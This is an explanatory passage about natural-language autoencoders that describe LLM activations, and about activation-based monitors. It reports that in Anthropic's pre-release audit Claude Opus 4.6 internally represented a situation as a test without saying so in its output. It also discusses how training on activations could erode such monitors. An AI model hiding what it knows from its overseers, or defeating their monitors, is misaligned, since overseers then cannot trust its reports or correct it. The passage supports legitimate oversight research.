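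Tools that read activations can sometimes reveal what a model's output leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The model under study doesn't change. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this tool showed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true.

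Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although Lindsey says that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Training on activations would put these monitors at risk, but it is uncertain how far the damage would spread. A linear probe and a tool that describes activations in words interpret the same activations differently, so the second tool might still work on a model trained against the probe. Researchers could test this in a case where the cheating is known before they train on the activations of a model whose misconduct is harder to verify.
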